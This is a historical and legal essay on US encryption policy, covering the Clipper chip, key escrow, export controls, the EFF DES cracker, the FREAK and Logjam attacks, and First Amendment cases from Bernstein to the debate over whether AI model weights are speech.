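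When Blaze's result came out, the standard had been in force for only a few weeks, but Mykotronx's facility had already been programming chips since September 1993. Officials had arranged an outside review, but only after announcing the product. Denning and the other four experts reported in July 1993 that they saw no significant risk of a hidden weakness in Skipjack. Blaze's result did not contradict them, because the fault he found was in the escrow mechanism around the cipher.

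Blaze's retrospective describes an agency that cooperated with outside researchers rather than one trying to hide a flaw. He and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories first learned of Clipper from *The New York Times*. NSA staff then came to answer their questions, and let Blaze and Steven Bellovin post a summary of the meeting online. They later lent him a newer device, a card for encrypting email that worked on the same principles, and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. He set out to learn how the device stopped people from leaving out the government's copy of the key, which was fundamental to the scheme. He needed no classified information for this, only a sample of the hardware and permission to experiment, which outside researchers could have had a year earlier.

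The Register's *Remember the Clipper chip?*, a report on a talk Blaze gave many years later, adds that some members of the Clipper team were alarmed enough to secretly brief the chip's opponents about weaknesses in its design. The article gives no source for this. If the claim is true, secrecy also stopped useful internal criticism from reaching the people who could have acted on it.

The design made secrecy hard to avoid. Once Skipjack was public, people could use it without escrow, so a full public review would have undermined the scheme. Officials could have let more outsiders test the escrow mechanism before production, but they could not offer the kind of open examination that DES had gone through, and many cryptographers would not trust the system without it.

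Clipper's faults were more serious because the manufacturer could not correct them in products already sold. The standard required that the identifier and keys go into the chip "once (and only once)", and that the chip resist later alteration. This kept users from disabling the escrow, but it also kept the government from improving it. During the comment period, one industry organisation had warned that a leaked device key would expose a device's past and future calls, and that the design could have prevented this. NIST replied that engineers might add technical controls to future chips. It gave a similar answer to someone who pointed out that the chip itself did not enforce the rule requiring two parties to take part. Denning and Smid considered the attack Blaze had found impractical on live telephone calls, and they too responded by describing safeguards for the production version of the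 email card. None of these remedies would have changed a chip already in someone's telephone. In his later talk, Blaze listed the difficulty of fixing flaws among the reasons Clipper was doomed.

NIST cited estimates that the chip's protection would last one to four years against a specialised laboratory spending $1 million to $4 million. A foreign intelligence service could easily afford that, though an ordinary criminal could not. A successful laboratory might recover the family key or the design of Skipjack, which were the same in every chip.

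In the 2011 paper, Blaze puts more weight on other problems. He doubts that escrow would have succeeded even with a sounder mechanism. A growing collection of users' keys would have been a very attractive target for eavesdroppers. The hardware also cost money, while ordinary computers could increasingly do the same encryption in software for almost nothing. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* gives the initial price as $16 for a blank chip and $26 for a programmed one. The programming facility could handle about 120 chips an hour, so supplying a million telephones would have taken nearly a year of work day and night, though the designers planned a faster system.

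Blaze (2016), in *Testimony of Prof. Matt Blaze*, made a broader case against escrow to Congress when the FBI was again asking for access to encrypted data. He said that nearly every escrow proposal so far had turned out to have serious, unanticipated design weaknesses. Engineers still find exploitable faults in ordinary encryption, where only the two people talking need the key. Escrow adds a third party, a store of keys and a procedure for releasing them, each of which can fail. Thousands of American law enforcement agencies may conduct wiretaps, and an escrow centre would have to identify any of them and respond quickly without tipping off the suspect. Blaze thought such a centre would inevitably release the wrong key or accept a fraudulent request at times.

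This is an argument from experience, and Blaze has been a critic of escrow since 1994. He said that researchers could not measure how much security escrow takes away, which makes it hard to show that a given design is safe enough. He did not claim to have proved that a secure system is impossible. Clipper's procedures illustrate the conflict between speed and care. Officers carrying disks by hand are difficult to impersonate, but the plan was to replace them with an electronic link that had a two-hour target.

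### Sales, declassification and withdrawal

AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the chip. The Clipper version of its telephone security device, the TSD-3600E, cost more than $1,000. No total sales figure seems to be public, but Blaze wrote in the caption of a Flickr photo, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, that the government was the only major customer and that most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. AT&T eventually sold the division that made them.

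Police managed without key escrow for a long time. Blaze's retrospective cites the latest federal wiretap report when he wrote, which covered 3,194 taps. Investigators encountered encryption in six of them, and it did not keep them from getting the evidence in any of the six. Blaze explained that a suspect's words, or the keys to them, usually exist unencrypted on some computer that investigators can reach. The figures predate end-to-end encryption becoming standard in popular messaging apps, so they show that the fears of 1993 were wrong for about two decades, but not necessarily permanently.

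On 23 June 1998 the NSA made Skipjack public, the first time it had declassified an encryption algorithm and made it commercially available, according to the Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998). The Defense Department was using Skipjack in Fortezza, the email card that Blaze had tested under an earlier name, and wanted companies to produce cheaper software and smart cards that would work with it. Schneier (1998) wrote in *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review* that the NSA wanted Fortezza in software and had no other way to get it. Five years earlier, the government had insisted that Skipjack stay secret and in hardware so that nobody could use it without escrow. By 1998 the government had no working escrow programme to protect, and secrecy was hindering its own suppliers.

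The standard formally remained in effect for another seventeen years. NIST withdrew it on 19 October 2015 along with five other obsolete standards, according to *Announcing the Withdrawal of Six (6) Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (2015). The agency had again asked for public comments and this time received one set, from an industry organisation that supported the withdrawal partly because someone might misuse the escrowed keys.

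## Why the government gave up both policies

In September 1998, three months after the NSA made Skipjack public, the White House stopped asking exporters to promise to build systems that gave officials access to encrypted data. A year later, it announced that American companies could export encryption with keys of any length to most customers. The new rules took effect in January 2000.

How these events apply as a precedent depends on why the government gave up the policies. If escrow ended because nobody can keep a large store of keys safe, the same objection applies to similar schemes today. If the export limits ended because foreign companies sold equally good products, limits on a product with very few suppliers might last longer. If lobbying ended both policies, a policy's survival may depend less on the quality of its engineering than on which companies stand to lose sales.

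### Longer keys in return for key recovery

After Clipper, officials wanted companies to build a form of escrow into their own software. They called it key recovery, a broader term for any system that lets someone other than the user recover the key or the text. As their main inducement, they offered to let companies export 56-bit products. The Bureau of Export Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that had just taken over encryption licensing, set out the terms in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996).

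A company could export 56-bit products without key recovery if it filed a business plan for developing or marketing products with it during 1997 and 1998. Officials would consider the scale of the company's research and how soon it would name a recovery agent, the party able to unlock customers' data. Permission lasted six months and could be renewed if the company met the milestones in its plan. The offer expired on 31 December 1998. Products with key recovery could use keys of any length, but officials with legal authority had to be able to read the data "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user".

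In effect, the government was offering 16 extra bits of key length to companies that would create a market for key recovery. In May 1997, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997), by eleven cryptographers and computer scientists including Diffie, Blaze and Schneier, explained why that market was unlikely to appear. A business might want a spare key to its stored files in case an employee lost the original, but it has no use for a spare key to a telephone call, because the two devices can agree on a new key if something goes wrong with the first. The police mainly wanted secret access to calls and messages, and no business needed secrecy to recover its own files.

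The group also described several dangers:

- **Theft.** A recovery agent's database would be a new target for thieves, because in many designs one stolen key could unlock all of a company's data. Each message would also have to indicate where its recovery information was, which would show thieves where to look.
- **Insider abuse.** Employees might misuse their access out of greed or because someone was blackmailing them. A government might use its access to help its own country's companies. Because recovery was secret, the owner of the key would have no chance to notice.
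- **Loss of forward secrecy.** Telephones can destroy a call's key when the call ends, and then nobody can decrypt a recording of it later. Key recovery requires someone to keep the means of decrypting it.
- **Complexity.** Agents would have two hours to check each request, and more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies might send them. A thief who obtained an officer's digital signature key could use it to forge requests for other people's keys.
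- **Cost.** Splitting each key between two agents would at least double the agents' costs. The authors thought that a worldwide system might cost many billions of dollars, but they did not calculate a figure.

Abelson and colleagues argued that these problems came from the government's requirements, so no change of design would remove them. They said that a secure system was far beyond the field's experience and that people might find the risks unacceptable, but they did not call it impossible. A second edition, *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (1998), described the main finding as "substantively unchallenged" a year later. They were judging their own work, but the government's case did rest mostly on the need for access.

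Officials argued that they were losing access to evidence they were legally entitled to collect. Attorney General Janet Reno was still making this case in September 1999, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999). She said that search and wiretap powers are useless if investigators cannot decrypt what they find in time, which could be decisive in a kidnapping or a terrorist plot. She may well have been right about the need, but that did not make a store of keys any safer. Senator Leahy's objection to Clipper also applied to key recovery, since criminals could use products without key recovery.

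The government dropped the condition before the offer expired, when the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) announced on 16 September 1998 that companies could export 56-bit products without a key recovery plan. Officials had to make some decision by the end of that year anyway, but by then the policy was also hurting sales. That month, a working group advising the Commerce Department reported that foreign governments and competitors were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door. The pressure for key recovery was therefore damaging the reputation even of products that did not include it.

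### The machine that broke 56-bit keys

Another event that summer had made 56-bit exports less valuable. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had organised comments against Clipper, built a machine to find DES keys by trying them one after another. The machine was an ordinary personal computer connected to a large array of custom chips. The foundation said it cost less than $250,000 and took under a year to build.

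The machine found the key to a test message after 56 hours, on 15 July 1998, according to O'Reilly's *"Cracking DES" Shows How the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Machine Beat Government Encryption* (1998). The decrypted message read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys." At 88 billion keys a second, the machine had tried about a quarter of the possible keys. An average search would have taken nearly five days.

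The previous record was 39 days, set by tens of thousands of computers working together over the internet. Diffie explained that the new machine mattered more because a company or criminal group could run one like it in private, whereas nobody could hide a project as large as the earlier one, and so nobody could use it to read someone else's secrets. The following January, the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers, working together, found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 1999).

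Cryptographers were not surprised, because Blaze and several others had calculated in 1996 that such machines were affordable. Yet according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, US officials were still claiming that decrypting a single DES message would take months and multimillion-dollar networks of computers. That claim was hard to sustain after July 1998, and companies then had little reason to adopt key recovery in return for a licence to export 56-bit encryption.

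This helps to explain why the White House freed 56-bit products for export two months later, although the timing does not prove that the machine caused the decision. It does less to explain why officials ended key-length limits altogether, because the government could have raised the cap to 64 or 80 bits instead. The 33 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, took a similar step in December 1998 when they agreed on a 64-bit threshold for mass-market products. Nine months later, the United States went well beyond that threshold.

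### Encryption made abroad

American companies had long argued that the export limits handed customers to foreign competitors. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a study led from George Washington University, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. Britain made 139 of them and Germany 104. At least 167 used one of five strong ciphers, such as Triple DES, and the researchers judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average.

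The working group's 1998 report, which the study reprints, gives the example of Brokat, a German company that had barely existed four years earlier. Brokat entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in browsers from Netscape or Microsoft, and it won half of the European market. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the export limits had cost American companies sales of the whole banking system as well as the encryption.

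Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry lobbying group, paid for part of the research. The count also gives obscure and successful products equal weight, so it is a poor measure of how many people used strong encryption. Hoffman and colleagues themselves cite a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which found that American software still dominated world markets. That study also found that customers could not judge a product's real strength and sometimes chose a foreign one because its label listed a stronger cipher.

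The figures are good evidence that determined buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the limits had stopped working, because most people used whatever encryption came with their American software. They had no legal force, since President Clinton had freed officials in 1996 from having to consider foreign competition. Their influence was political, because companies could use them to argue that the controls were reducing American jobs and sales while serious adversaries bought from somebody else.

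### Industry, Congress and online commerce

The government had received similar advice from its own experts in the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Thirteen of the sixteen committee members had clearance to see secret material, and those thirteen concluded that the public could debate encryption policy reasonably without it. This weakened the argument that outsiders would agree with the government if they knew what it knew.

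The committee recommended relaxing export controls gradually but keeping some of them to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt. It wanted 56-bit products to be easy to export, with no promise of key recovery required. It also advised against promoting escrow aggressively, because nobody had run such a system on a large scale or shown that it would solve the worst problems facing the police. The committee suggested that the government try escrow on its own communications first and put money into new investigative techniques, which it thought would achieve more than pressing escrow on "a resistant market".

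A few months later the administration offered to allow 56-bit exports, but only with the recovery condition. As the web grew, it had to make exceptions for one industry after another, which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* lists. In May 1997 the Commerce Department said it would approve exports of any key length for products designed for financial transactions. In 1998 the administration extended favourable treatment to insurers, health organisations and, with some restrictions, online merchants. American companies could also send encryption of any strength to their foreign subsidiaries.

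By 1999 the export rules varied by country, industry and key length. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre complained at the September briefing that this complexity led to mistakes and security risks. Many of the largest commercial users already had some exemption, which made it harder to justify the limits on everyone else.

Congress was considering removing the limits itself. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which Representative Bob Goodlatte introduced in February 1999, would have ended licensing for many products and barred the government from requiring key escrow. It eventually had 258 co-sponsors, a majority of the 435-member House but fewer than the 290 votes needed to override a veto if every member voted. Its passage was far from certain. Five House committees reported different versions, two of which would have allowed strict controls, and the full House never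 voted on the bill.

In *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, the journalist McCullagh (1999) doubted that the bill alone could have forced the administration to act, since opponents could have blocked it in the Senate and Clinton had threatened a veto. Another possible explanation was Vice President Al Gore's presidential ambitions, because Gore was in Silicon Valley around the time of the announcement. McCullagh did not find this fully convincing either, because technology executives cared more about other issues, such as internet taxation.

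Officials denied that they had given in. Hamre said the Defense Department had written the first draft of the new policy because it was the largest user of computer networks and needed strong encryption itself. He objected to the SAFE Act because it would have removed meaningful technical review before export and reports on where products went afterwards, both of which the department considered essential. Reno said in her prepared remarks that the policy "substantially relaxes export controls", but when a reporter later asked whether she would call it a relaxation, she said no.

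Hamre had an obvious reason to present a retreat as the department's own idea. But the administration gave up the limits that industry most disliked and kept the two powers that Congress might otherwise have taken away, which is consistent with his account.

### How much the courts contributed

The lawsuits over encryption exports belong among these causes, but the order of events limits how much they can explain.

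| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1996 | Commerce offers 56-bit exports in return for key recovery plans |
| May 1997 | Abelson and colleagues publish their report |
| July 1998 | The Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine breaks 56-bit DES |
| September 1998 | The White House drops the key recovery condition |
| May 1999 | A federal appeals panel rules for Bernstein |
| June 1999 | Hoffman and colleagues count 805 foreign products |
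| 16 September 1999 | The White House announces the end of most export limits |
| 30 September 1999 | The appeals court withdraws the Bernstein ruling and agrees to rehear the case |
| 14 January 2000 | The new export rules take effect |
| April 2000 | A second appeals court rules for Peter Junger, a law professor |

The Bernstein ruling, which held that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment, came eight months after the White House dropped the key recovery condition and four months before the September 1999 announcement. It may have influenced that announcement, since the government risked losing again. But no court had yet forced the government to change its rules. The trial judge's order protected only Bernstein and was on hold during the appeal. The Junger decision came too late to affect the January rules.

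The litigation probably mattered more to one part of those rules, the exemption for source code that programmers publish for free. Officials did not mention such code at the September briefing, but by January they had exempted it from both licensing and technical review. The Bureau said it was responding to open-source software development, and the Congressional Research Service reports that companies, privacy groups and internet advocates had criticised the original proposal. The change also helped the government in court. The appeals court sent Bernstein's case back to the original panel to reconsider under the new rules, and in February 2000 the Commerce Department reportedly told him that he could post his code.

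Commercial pressure is the best explanation for the end of the export limits as a whole. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) traces the new rules to a "protracted tug of war" between the computer industry and the government. The think tank New America gives more credit to a coalition of companies, privacy advocates and technical experts. The two accounts are compatible, because the experts supplied arguments and the companies had the influence to make Congress listen. Foreign competition made the limits expensive, and the DES machine made the 56-bit compromise unworkable.

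Key recovery had a weakness that a less hostile Congress would not have fixed. Customers were expected to pay for a feature that made their communications less secure and gave them almost nothing in return.

### What the January 2000 rule freed and what it kept

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) ended key-length limits for nearly all private customers but kept export controls in place.

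| Export | Treatment from 14 January 2000 |
|---|---|
| Products of any key length, to companies and individuals | No individual licence, usually after one technical review |
| Retail products of any key length, to foreign governments | The same |
| Other products, to foreign governments | Licence still required |
| Public source code with no licensing fee | No licence or review, but the exporter had to send the government a copy or its web address |
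| Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Existing restrictions stayed in place |

An exporter could usually ship to private customers 30 days after filing a complete request for review, even if the Bureau had not finished. The Bureau also accepted that posting public source code online did not, by itself, mean that the author knew someone in a prohibited country would download it, so programmers no longer had to check the location of each website visitor.

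The government still learned what companies were selling and where some of the products went. A reporter asked Hamre why anyone would want a report on a product that had already left the country. Hamre replied that the agencies had to understand what encryption people were using to develop tools against it.

In October 2000 the Commerce Department loosened the rules again for 23 countries, including the whole European Union. Its *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000) explains that the EU had relaxed its own controls and that the administration had promised not to leave American exporters at a disadvantage. By then officials openly cited foreign competition, which they had refused to treat as decisive in 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes the policy as still based on review, reporting and licences for some government customers.

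### Did the government lose?

The government plainly failed on escrow, since it wanted key recovery throughout the world's communications and got almost none. Export limits did better when judged by their purpose, which the National Research Council's committee had described as delay. Seven and a half years passed between the 40-bit agreement of 1992 and the January 2000 rule. In that time the web and email reached the general public, and the mass-market programs that Americans sold abroad generally had 40-bit or, later, 56-bit keys. The delay was substantial, though nobody has measured how much intelligence it preserved.

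The delay caused problems that outlasted the policy. The export rules had also limited the public keys that computers use to agree on a shared key, usually to 512 bits. (Public keys have to be much longer than shared keys because attackers can break them faster than by trying every possibility.) Programmers built these weak "export" options into web software, and many websites still supported them fifteen years after the rules had changed.

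In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website altered their opening messages to request an export-grade key. The website supplied one, and a bug made many browsers accept it even though they had asked for a stronger one. Finding the matching private key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing power. The NSA's public website was among those that still offered export-grade keys.

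The Logjam attack followed in May and exploited a similar 512-bit option in another method of agreeing on keys. This time the flaw was in the web's encryption protocol itself. After about a week of initial computation, the researchers could break individual connections in roughly a minute. Officials had designed the limits to keep foreign communications readable for American intelligence, but by 2015 the limits made it possible for anyone with a modest budget to attack users in any country, including the United States.

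The agencies also found other ways to get information. In 1999, Reno told reporters that the "stronger tools" for law enforcement would come from a technical support centre at the FBI, which would help police obtain usable evidence under their existing powers. The administration's accompanying bill would have funded the centre and let investigators keep their methods secret in court. McCullagh thought this little-noticed provision might partly explain the change of policy. Congress never passed the bill, but the agencies kept working on ways around encryption. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 described a large NSA programme for defeating encryption, partly by influencing technical standards and commercial products.

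These methods are less convenient for governments than escrow because investigators usually have to find a weakness in a particular device or product. They also give agencies a reason to leave such weaknesses unfixed. Even so, they suggest that escrow was never the only way to get access.

### The argument over access since 2000

The new export policy survived the terrorist attacks of 2001, as the title of Diffie and Landau's *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* indicates. The dispute over access to encrypted data continued. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* connects the 1990s with the FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple unlock an iPhone that had belonged to Syed Farook, one of the attackers in the San Bernardino, California, mass shooting. Apple refused to write the necessary software. The FBI dropped the case after an outside party found a way into the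 phone, so the courts never settled whether the FBI could compel a company to write such software.

In early 2025 the French Senate amended a drug-trafficking bill to require messaging services to give investigators readable copies of encrypted messages. Opponents objected, much as Abelson and colleagues had in 1997, that a way in for the police would be a weakness for everyone. The National Assembly rejected the measure in March, and the bill passed without it.

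Britain went further in January 2025, when the government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups so that Apple cannot read them. The order reportedly covered users worldwide. In February, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain rather than build a way around it. The US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said in August that Britain had agreed to withdraw its demand, but in October the press reported a second order, limited to British users.

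The British government kept more of its citizens' data within reach by making stronger iCloud encryption unavailable, even though Apple announced no new back door. Apple holds the keys to ordinary iCloud backups and can hand over their contents when the law requires it. American export limits had worked in much the same way. In both cases, determined users could get stronger encryption from another supplier, but popular products came without it.

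## Code as speech, from Bernstein to AI models

Lawsuits did little to end the export limits on encryption, but they left a legal argument that opponents of AI controls still use. The US First Amendment forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. If source code is speech, requiring a licence to publish it is a prior restraint, a limit on speech before it happens, and American courts presume such limits invalid. Daniel Bernstein won an appeal with this argument in May 1999, but his victory lasted less than five months. How far the argument protects AI models, or the chips that run them, depends on what the judges in the encryption cases decided.

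### Snuffle

Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, partly as a comment on the export rules. The rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output that nobody can practically reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd because anyone could build an encryption system around a hash function, and Snuffle showed how. Fletcher noted in the appeals ruling that the source code ran to fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function. Somebody had to add one and compile (translate) the program into object code before it could encrypt anything.

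On 30 June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether the export rules covered his Snuffle code and a paper that described it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later set out the correspondence. In August the department classified Snuffle as a "defense article", but said a commercial product containing it might not fall under State Department control. Bernstein could not tell whether the answer covered the paper, and contentious letters the following spring did not settle the question. In July 1993 he divided his work into five items and asked about each: the paper, the encryption code, the decryption code and two sets of instructions in English. In October the department replied that all five were defense articles, so on its reading the academic paper needed the same kind of licence as a weapon.

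Bernstein sued in 1995. That June the department wrote that it had meant only the two code files and that the paper did not appear to be covered. In July 1996, four years after his first request, it confirmed that he could publish the paper freely. He could also publish or teach the instructions, but would need a licence if he exported them to help a foreigner operate encryption software.

### The trial judge's rulings

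Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein three times. Early in the case she held that source code was speech, which allowed him to argue a constitutional claim. On 9 December 1996 she held that the State Department's licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. She rejected several of his other complaints, including the claim that the word "export" was too vague.

Three weeks earlier, President Clinton had signed an order moving control of most encryption exports to the Commerce Department. In it, he declared that the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" rather than its "informational value", wording that seems intended to answer a First Amendment challenge. Bernstein added the new rules to his lawsuit. He also argued that the President had no power to make them, because the emergency-powers law on which they partly rested excludes exports of information.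 The 1997 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes an exception to that exclusion for goods already under certain export controls, which made his argument harder to sustain.

Patel accepted that the President appeared to have the authority, but in August 1997 she struck down the new rules on First Amendment grounds too. According to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States*, she found that the rules covered ordinary scholarly work involving encryption code, such as teaching a class, speaking at a conference or writing to colleagues online, and that the exemption for print made "little or no sense". She barred the government from enforcing the rules against Bernstein or anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program.

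### The appeals ruling of May 1999

On 6 May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Patel's judgment two to one, with Judge Betty Fletcher writing for the majority. Bernstein was challenging the whole licensing system rather than one refusal. Courts allow such a challenge only if the rule is closely enough connected with expression and gives officials wide power to suppress speech they dislike.

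The rules clearly gave officials the power, because their guidance was no more specific than national security and foreign policy. The government promised not to judge programs by their content. Fletcher thought the promise irrelevant, because people start to censor themselves as soon as an official has such power, whether or not the official abuses it.

The connection with expression was harder to establish. Fletcher reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read as well as for computers to process. Cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations, because it states a method more exactly than English does and lets colleagues test it. In her view, the fact that Bernstein could have described Snuffle in prose did not justify requiring a license for the code. She observed that Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without graphs, and that nobody would accept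 this as a reason to license economics papers that contain them.

The government replied that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can operate a machine without conveying information to anyone. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot use source code until someone compiles it, so people are part of its intended audience. More importantly, she rejected the idea that "one drop" of function could remove the protection that expression would otherwise have. Computers would soon respond to spoken commands, she reasoned, and that would not give the government the power to license talking. She added in a footnote that when the Supreme Court considered the case of David O'Brien, who had burned his draft card in protest, it did not begin by asking whether the fire also had a practical function, such as keeping him warm.

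After finding that the rules restrained speech, the court still had to decide whether they had the strict safeguards that can make a licensing system for speech constitutional. The Supreme Court had listed these in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. The applicant must be able to get a prompt court decision. The censor, not the applicant, must also go to court and prove that the speech should be stopped, although judges disagree about whether this applies to every licensing system. Commerce's rules failed the first two requirements, because a referral to the President had no deadline and no court could review a refusal. The government may also block a publication that would surely do direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation, but it did not claim that Snuffle would.

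Fletcher emphasised that her ruling was narrow. She wrote that much software expresses nothing, and she took no position on object code. She also assumed that Commerce would have kept its controls on encryption hardware even if it could no longer require licences for source code. The panel left Patel's broader order in place only because it was unwilling to rewrite the regulations line by line.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He saw source code mainly as a tool for building an encryption machine, since a few keystrokes could turn it into a working program. He agreed that scholars like Bernstein sometimes use code to explain ideas, but said that most people who receive encryption code want to keep their messages secret and cannot read the code. He therefore considered exporting code to be conduct, like exporting a device, and thought the exemption for printed code showed that the government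 was concerned with what the code did. Nelson would have rejected Bernstein's challenge to the rules as a whole but let him argue that they violated his own rights as a scholar.

Fletcher and Nelson were closer than the vote suggests, since both accepted that Bernstein's own use of code could be speech and disagreed only about other people's use. Judge Myron Bright, who supplied the second vote for the majority, wrote separately that Nelson had a valid point about function and that the Supreme Court might want to take the case. Fletcher's strongest reply to Nelson was that Bernstein had filed statements from many cryptographers and programmers about how they used source code, and the government had filed nothing to contradict them. A court considering a different kind of file would have different evidence and might well agree with Nelson.

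### What is left of the encryption cases

The panel's opinion binds no court, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the government then settled with Bernstein and let him post his paper and code. The lawsuit was dismissed after the rules changed, and no new appeals ruling replaced the old one. Other courts have still cited Fletcher's opinion for its reasoning, and people in Silicon Valley still summarize it as "code is speech". Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the slogan is far too broad. He reads the case as showing only that something can be both code and speech, which leaves open whether a particular rule restricts the speech or the function.

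In March 1996 a federal trial court in Washington ruled against Philip Karn, an engineer who could export a cryptography textbook but not a disk of the code printed in it. The court assumed that the code on the disk was speech, but held that the government was regulating the disk for what it could do on a computer. Such a rule faces a milder test, named for the O'Brien draft card case, which requires it to serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression and to restrict speech no more than that interest requires. The court thought the export rules passed. Within one year, two trial judges had reached opposite results on the same licensing system, largely because the judge in Karn's case considered what the rule was for, while the judge in Bernstein's considered how much power it gave officials.

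The third case has the best claim to be law today. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to publish encryption programs together with a textbook, *Computers and the Law*. The government let him export the book without a licence, but not the programs. In 1998 a trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that encryption software does the same job as encryption hardware and that people nearly always export it for that job. In April 2000 an appeals court disagreed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes the court's qualification that courts should consider the "functional capabilities" of code when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The appeals court sent the case back for a decision under the new export rules.

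The Junger ruling was never withdrawn, but it gives programmers less protection than Bernstein's panel did, because a government with a good enough reason can still restrict what the code does. In a 2001 case about a program that unlocked DVDs, for example, the appeals court in New York agreed that the program's code was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

Even the modest version of the principle has critics. Rozenshtein quotes another law professor, Orin Kerr, who objects to the idea that code is speech because it conveys information about itself. Kerr pointed out that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand somebody the padlock, and that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery. If conveying information in this way were enough to make something speech, the First Amendment would cover everything people make or do.

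### Whether model weights are speech

An AI model's weights are harder to fit into these rulings than Snuffle was, because a developer who publishes them gives the public a working product in the form of billions of numbers that nobody can read. How the rulings apply to weights became a practical question in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration required export licences for certain weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations if their developers keep the weights private. The Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

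A year earlier, a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and the software company Mozilla had warned the Commerce Department that controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment. Rozenshtein wrote his article in reply. He would protect code when its role in communication outweighs its role in running a machine. He thinks weights clearly fail this test, because people don't use them to communicate with one another and their main purpose is to make a computer produce an answer from an input. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the short program that defines a small model, but even an expert looking at its weights sees only numbers. He likens weights to object code, which programmers also rarely read.

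Rozenshtein considers the reply that weights are scientific data, like the output of a seismograph. He rejects the comparison because people mostly use weights to operate something, not to describe the world. But he allows that a ban on sharing weights might go so far that it stopped people from using AI models at all. They may have a right to use them, just as they have a right to buy a video game whose object code is not speech. Someone might also publish weights to protest AI regulation. That would be expression, but the government could still win under the less strict O'Brien test. Rozenshtein's argument doesn't come from hostility to open models, which he generally supports.

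Three months later, Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, defended nearly the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). Under strict scrutiny, the hardest test a law can face, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Paradis separates the algorithms that run a language model from the weights they work on. Algorithms are instructions, and courts have long allowed some regulation of instructions, for example on how to evade tax or make drugs. He argues that the weights represent a huge collection of writing, which is speech in its purest form.

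Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 social media case in which the Supreme Court treated compiling other people's speech as expression, even when a company does it with algorithms and on an enormous scale. Developers likewise choose what their models learn from. A model trained only on transcripts from Fox News would answer differently from one trained only on transcripts from MSNBC. Chinese developers remove politically sensitive material from training data so that their models express approved ideas, which suggests that governments see something in weights worth censoring. Music on a compact disc is protected even though nobody can read the pits on the disc, which weakens the objection that nobody can read weights.

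The disc comparison is weaker than it first appears, because a player recovers the performance the musicians recorded, whereas a language model writes sentences its developers have never seen, including ones that contradict each other. Paradis concedes that weights do not convey particular ideas as a sentence does, but he answers that existing law has never required this. His argument is most persuasive against a law aimed at a model's opinions. If Congress banned models trained on one party's speeches, it would be hard to say that the ban was only about what a machine could do. His argument is less persuasive against a limit based on a model's ability to write working cyberattacks, and Paradis himself says strict scrutiny does not always defeat national security laws.

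Mark and Scher, researchers at two AI safety organisations, use Paradis's division between algorithms and weights but reach the opposite conclusion. They want the government to be able to keep dangerous models off the market. They think the First Amendment probably covers training and inference algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them, as cryptographers did with Snuffle, but probably does not cover weights. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans convey ideas between architects and builders and whose appearance may be expressive. A city can still regulate the building's lift shafts and fire exits.

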